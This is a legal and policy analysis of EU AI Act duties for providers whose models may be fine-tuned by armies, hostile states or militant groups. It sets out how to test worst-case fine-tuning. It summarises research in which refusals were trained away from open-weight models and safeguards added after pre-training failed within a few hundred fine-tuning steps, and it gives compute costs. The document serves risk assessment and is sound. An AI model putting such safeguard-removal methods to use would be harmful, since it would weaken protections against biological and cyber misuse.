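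The military exclusion doesn't remove the original provider's duty in the allied case, at least if the model is also on general sale. Secrecy may still limit what the provider tells the AI Office. Measure 7.7 of the Code allows redactions in the report on the model where national security laws that apply to the signatory require them. Those laws need not be European, so an American provider seems able to rely on American secrecy law, which Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union wouldn't allow. But the Code can't override a formal request from the Commission, so the provider may no longer be able to withhold information once the AI Office asks for it specifically.

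The provider of an open-weight model can foresee that a hostile force might use it, even without knowing which one. Appendix 1.3.3 requires the provider to consider the capacity and motivation of malicious actors, and it does not exclude states.

Whether the harm is systemic depends on what the force does with the model. A cyberattack on European power stations would fall under cyber offence, one of the risks that the Code's signatories must always examine. The Code's description of this risk covers significantly increasing the potential impact of attacks, as well as lowering the barrier to entry. The model could therefore pose this risk even if a foreign army already had skilled hackers, because automation could let them attack many more targets. By contrast, a targeting assistant for a war outside Europe would be unlikely to significantly affect the Union market, whether or not conventional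 weapons count as a risk category under the Code.

On 25 June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, issued its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). "Systemic" there refers to financial stability, so the warning doesn't settle how to apply Article 3(65), but it makes it harder for a provider to argue that nobody could foresee large-scale cyber harm from AI.

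The military exclusion does not excuse the provider from assessing the risk that a hostile foreign force will fine-tune its model. One of the exclusion's purposes is to respect the Member States' responsibility for their own security, so it would be perverse to treat it as a reason not to assess attacks on those states. The foreign force's own systems may well be outside the Act, but the provider's duty concerns the model it released.

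Closed weights make hostile fine-tuning less likely, though a state can try to steal them. The Code requires companies to protect unreleased weights at least against insiders and against non-state attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A company that expects a threat from a hostile intelligence service must include it in its security goal. The company should also consider what the service could do with stolen weights, including fine-tuning the model.

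The duty to assess is clearest when a non-state group does the fine-tuning. The specified risks concern malicious actors who gain abilities they previously lacked, and a small group has far more to gain than an army that already has laboratories and hackers. The harm must still be large enough and specific to the most advanced models, which rules out a militia's propaganda tool built on an ordinary model. A fine-tune that helped a group produce a pathogen would very probably qualify.

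The AI Office will be able to compare providers' scenarios for CBRN attacks with its own. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI announced that its consortium would supply the Office with threat models, benchmarks for particular scenarios and assessments of leading models. Under Measure 2.1, signatories must take account of relevant information that the Office communicates to them. If the Office passes on a scenario in which a group fine-tunes an open model, signatories will find it hard to leave out.

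The military exclusion is least relevant here, because a terrorist group isn't exercising any state's responsibility for national security. Private military companies and militias that work for a government are harder to classify, but the provider doesn't have to classify them, because its assessment depends on what they could do with the model.

### Whether lawful military use is a risk

A provider could argue that it has nothing to assess when the customer is a lawful army. Defence is a legitimate task of the state, and a model that helps the Union defend itself improves public security, whereas Article 3(65) refers to negative effects. The legislature also left military systems to public international law and to the Member States. If the AI Office could question a provider about an army's use of its model, it would be indirectly supervising what Article 2(3) excludes from its supervision,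 and in the case of a weapon it would come close to reviewing defence policy.

The argument for requiring this assessment is that the provider's duty applies to the model, not to the military use that the Act excludes. The assessment places no duties on the armed forces and doesn't require them to justify their operations to EU authorities. The provider assesses what the model could do after a certain kind of training, which is the same whether a defence ministry or a criminal does the training. A provider with other customers has to assess the same capabilities for them anyway.

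The reply is stronger, but the provider's argument does limit what the assessment should cover. The provider shouldn't have to judge whether a strike was justified, because the intended results of a lawful operation will rarely meet the definition of systemic risk. It should still assess the risks of theft, accidents, loss of control and spread into civilian networks. Examining the model without its refusals would cover much of this for both the ministry's version and a terrorist's, so including the military version may add little work.

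Mitigation is harder to separate from military policy. Under Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's Code, a signatory may proceed only if it considers the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If this meant taking a model away from an army during an operation, the state could object under the first part of Article 2(3). The provider could often avoid the conflict by agreeing on less intrusive measures, such as keeping the less restricted version in a secure facility. An objection to a particular measure wouldn't justify skipping the assessment.

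### Open weights, hosted access and contract terms

A provider must work out more in advance if it plans to publish the weights, because it can't later recall the copies that people have downloaded or see how they train them. Its duty under the Code to protect the weights also ends on publication, because they are no longer secret. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and for an open release this is the provider's last chance to prevent misuse. The provider should therefore assume that hostile forces and non-state groups will have the model without its safeguards, and decide whether it can accept that.

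If the original provider can't, it may keep the weights private at first and give access only to vetted users. Measure 5.1 lists both as possible mitigations. Monitoring can continue after an open release, but only through public traces such as modified versions in online libraries, and a hostile army is unlikely to upload its version.

An open licence can also restrict dangerous uses. In Section 4.2.1 of the Guidelines, the European Commission accepts safety terms in open-source licences if they are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups of users. A ban on all military use might exceed these limits and make the model lose its open-source status under the Act, but that status gives no exemption to a model with systemic risk. The greater weakness of licence restrictions is that a hostile force will ignore them.

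When a provider offers fine-tuning through an API, it can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and withdraw it. If the provider controls the weights, the fine-tune is probably the provider's own version of the model, so the provider should assess it directly rather than as a scenario. Measure 7.6 doesn't require a full assessment of every customer's version. The provider normally has to update its report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, and also whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. Ordinary training on maintenance manuals wouldn't affect that case, but a service that let military customers switch off refusals on biological weapons could. The provider would then need to finish the new assessment before offering the service.

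When the model runs inside a ministry's data centre, the provider may know little more than it would after an open release, except who has the model. A contract can supply some of the missing information. The ministry could agree to report thefts and serious malfunctions, to describe in general terms what it has trained the model to do, and to give notice if its training approaches a third of the original compute. Recital (e) of the chapter anticipates agreements to share such information while protecting sensitive material. The provider should ask for these terms before it hands over the weights, while it still has some bargaining power.

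Limits on use are harder to obtain from a powerful customer. Constantin reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, insisted that the department needs software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Constantin argues that a European developer in the same dispute would have only its contract to rely on.

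A provider that accepts "all lawful purposes" can't later claim that a particular lawful use was unforeseeable. A narrower contract helps the provider decide where to concentrate its assessment, since a customer allowed to use the model only for logistics is less likely to train it for cyber operations. But a prohibited use can still be foreseeable. The Code suggests that signatories monitor for breaches of their use restrictions, which implies that some customers may break them.

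## Testing what fine-tuning could make of a model

An original provider can't examine the version of its model that an army or a militia will make, but it can make and test a similar one. Testing only the released model can badly understate what a fine-tuned version could do. In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI gave the model long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and it scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a version that did answer and had extra practice in biology, and this version beat the approximate score of human experts.

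*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats standard evaluations as only a lower bound on the worst case. It recommends fine-tuning tests as a necessary step before developers publish weights, and advises them to consider a range of modified versions, since many people will change the same model in different ways.

### The steps of a fine-tuning test

The provider starts by choosing an actor to imitate and specifying that actor's skill, money and data. A test is weak if its scenario describes a hostile intelligence service but its training budget is a student's. The provider also should not assume that modifiers lack good tools. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) described software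 for training it further on examples and by reinforcement learning.

The provider then picks a capability narrow enough to score, rather than something as broad as "useful in war". For example, a program can check whether a model has broken into a practice network. If every model scores close to zero or close to full marks, the task is too hard or too easy to show a change.

The provider then trains the model on data relevant to the capability, holding back some questions for the final test. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the provider has not found the highest score the model could reach. The provider should also check for remaining refusals, which look like inability in the results, and for damage to the model's general skills.

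Testers should compare the finished version with the unmodified model to see what the training added, and with other open models to see what the actor could already get elsewhere. Comparing it with human experts or a well-studied closed model gives some idea of its absolute level of capability. All the models should have the same tools, because a model that can search the web will often beat an equally capable one that can't.

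Finally, the provider judges the added risk. It should have decided before seeing the scores what result would stop the release, because afterwards it will be tempted to set the limit just above them.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the main public example of this kind of testing. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, studied gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as the one behind EdgeRunner 20B. They assumed an adversary that had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but couldn't have built a comparable model from scratch.

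The researchers made one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused unsafe requests, and gave others more training in biology or cybersecurity. The biology data included public and internal question sets, and laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for gpt-oss to find. The biology version could also browse the web. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

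The comparison models were three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" in both fields under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

The training clearly helped in biology, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it for that. On four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

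The training did little to improve the model's performance in cybersecurity. Its score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Other training and sampling methods added no more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as bad time management and clumsy use of tools, which the model had already received a lot of training in.

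Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability to what open models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the model had not reached High in either field.

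The comparison with other open models is fairly convincing because it was biased against gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rivals or give them the same tools, so the rivals' worst-case capabilities were probably higher than their scores. The estimate of how capable gpt-oss itself could become is less certain. They acknowledge that their datasets were small, that the cyber data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that further pre-training on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have increased the model's capabilities more.

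METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR was satisfied with the response to five of its six most urgent points. The exception was its request for clear criteria for High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores but not how close they came to the level that would have stopped the release.

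The review also didn't cover modifiers with more resources than the imagined adversary. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the new weights. A defence contractor that did similar retraining would also have been outside the study.

### How the comparison has aged

In 2025, it was reassuring if an open model scored below o3, because o3 itself was below High. That is no longer true of the best closed model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra is the company's first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. An open model could score well below Astra and still be dangerous, so a provider now needs to measure its model against an absolute limit as well as against a closed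 model.

The open models have also improved. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. TechInformed gives a score of 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model on cyber tasks. It also reports that Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks on the engine behind the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

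These improvements expose a weakness in judging only the added risk. Each developer in turn can truthfully report that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last open release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach the High or Critical level without any single large step. A provider assessing military fine-tuning should therefore ask how much harm the modified model could do, even if a rival's model could do nearly as much.

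### Filtering the training data

A provider could also try to make its model a poor starting point for dangerous fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents, and filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute.

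The filtered models scored much lower on the removed subject, in some tests no better than chance, and showed no clear loss of other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on papers about that subject. After 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, they still scored well below the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after pre-training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard quickly lost its effect even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopaedia text, so a contractor could weaken it by accident while training on maintenance manuals.

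The attack used only 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, about a six-hundredth of what a modifier could use without passing the one-third threshold. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to do this could easily train for longer, and they expect good data to be harder to obtain. They cite a cost of over $200,000 to produce the collection their data came from and its tests. The need for such data would stop some small groups, but it would hardly stop a state weapons laboratory that already has it.

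Filtering also failed when the filtered models were given a passage containing the answer, since they then did well on questions about the removed subject. A second safeguard made this harder, but none of the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. Armed forces often connect models to their own document libraries, which would routinely supply the missing knowledge.

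O'Brien (2026) has since become more pessimistic, writing that filtering alone is insufficient for open models and that the 2025 study may have painted "a too rosy picture". The study had played down the importance of documents supplied to the model, on the grounds that a person with a search engine could read them without its help. O'Brien considers this argument out of date because AI agents now greatly speed up the work of skilled people. If O'Brien is right, a well-staffed army might gain more from a filtered model than the 2025 results suggest.

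Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's offensive cyber skills before a planned release of its weights. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning. The model scored 81% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a version without these measures, and still beat its predecessor. It therefore kept most of the skill, and the scores don't measure how quickly a military modifier could restore what was lost.

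### Test budgets and the one-third threshold

For an original model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider that uses 10^22 FLOP for a test reaches 0.06% of that threshold. The table converts several budgets into compute, assuming H100 chips at 40% utilisation and an illustrative rent of $2.50 per chip-hour.

| Budget | Added compute (FLOP) | Share of original compute | Share of the one-third limit |
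|---|---|---|---|
| About $18,000 (the small test) | 10^22 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| $1 million | 5.7 × 10^23 | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| $10 million | 5.7 × 10^24 | 11% | 34% |
| About $29 million (the limit) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 33% | 100% |

The adversary with a seven-figure budget in Wallace and colleagues' paper falls between the second and third rows, with at least 57 times the compute of the small test. A defence ministry could reach the compute in the last row for less than the price of a modern fighter aircraft. So a lack of money won't limit military modifiers to anything near the compute used in the test, although a lack of data might.

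The gap between the small test and the limit matters little for training on documents. If the original provider trained on 15 trillion tokens, the small test covers about 3 billion. EdgeRunner 20B's training probably used about 5 billion, so the test is about the right size for a fine-tune on a military library. Reaching the limit would take 5 trillion tokens, far more than any collection of field manuals. An intelligence service with years of intercepted messages might have that much text, but most of it would teach the model nothing dangerous.

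Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can use almost any amount of compute, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Additional training hardly improved gpt-oss at cyber tasks, which suggests that a model with weak general skills gains little from specialised practice. Cursor greatly improved Kimi K2.5 at programming, but used far more compute than the threshold allows. Neither case shows how much a model would improve with 10% or 30% of its original training compute.

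A military cyber unit would also have better training material than 264 competition puzzles. It would have records of real operations and practice networks that resemble its targets. The gap therefore probably matters for models that armed forces train to act on their own, especially in cyber operations. A small test that finds no improvement in these cases is weak evidence of safety.

The provider can narrow the gap by running the same test with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The largest run would use 2% of the original training compute and cost about $1.8 million at the same rental price, which the developer of such a model can presumably afford. If the score barely changes over the two tenfold increases, a larger budget is less likely to change it. If the score keeps rising, the provider should assume that a well-funded army would go further, and allow for that in its safety margin.

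### Tests for military use

To assess systemic risk, a provider needs to know whether military fine-tuning would make the model much better at tasks such as attacking civilian networks or developing chemical weapons, but not whether it would help the model write better patrol orders.

The most relevant data may be secret, and the provider can't get it without the customer's help. The provider can instead train the model on public doctrine, much as EdgeRunner AI did. This would teach the model military vocabulary and procedure, and the provider could test whether such training weakens the model's refusals as a side effect. The model wouldn't learn how a particular air-defence radar fails, or which flaws a cyber unit has found and kept secret.

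Tests that give the model the missing information can partly make up for this. A provider could write realistic but fictional secrets, such as an invented power company's network plan and a list of its weaknesses, and check whether the model can use them to build a working attack on a simulation. If it can, the missing information is the main obstacle, and a real army may have that information. If the model still fails because it loses track of a long task, the army's files alone won't fix that.

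Military tasks are also hard to score because two competent officers can disagree about a campaign plan. EdgeRunner AI keeps its military test questions secret, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents an original provider from using them. To test for systemic risk, the provider can often use dual-use tasks with checkable results, such as penetrating a practice network or finding the error in a laboratory protocol.

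The scores need a different interpretation when the actor is an army, because OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help for novices and an army can employ experts. A more useful test would give specialists a harmless task similar to the dangerous one, with and without the modified model, and measure how much time the model saves them. A model that lets ten people do the work of a hundred increases what the army can do, even if it teaches them nothing new.

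An allied defence ministry could fill some of the remaining gaps without handing over its data. The provider could supply dual-use tests for the ministry to run before and after its own training, and the ministry would report only whether any score had risen by more than an agreed amount. Even that could reveal what a secret programme is for, so some ministries would refuse. Another option is to use reviewers with security clearance. METR did comparable work for OpenAI. It saw descriptions of the training data and records of the tests, and gave OpenAI its report to approve before publication.

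A provider that trains a dangerous version for testing also has to protect it. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. Such a version might be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than the original, because the service would not have to do the additional training itself. Hostile armies won't report how their fine-tuned models score, so in their case the provider has to rely on its own tests and leave a wider margin for what those tests could have missed.
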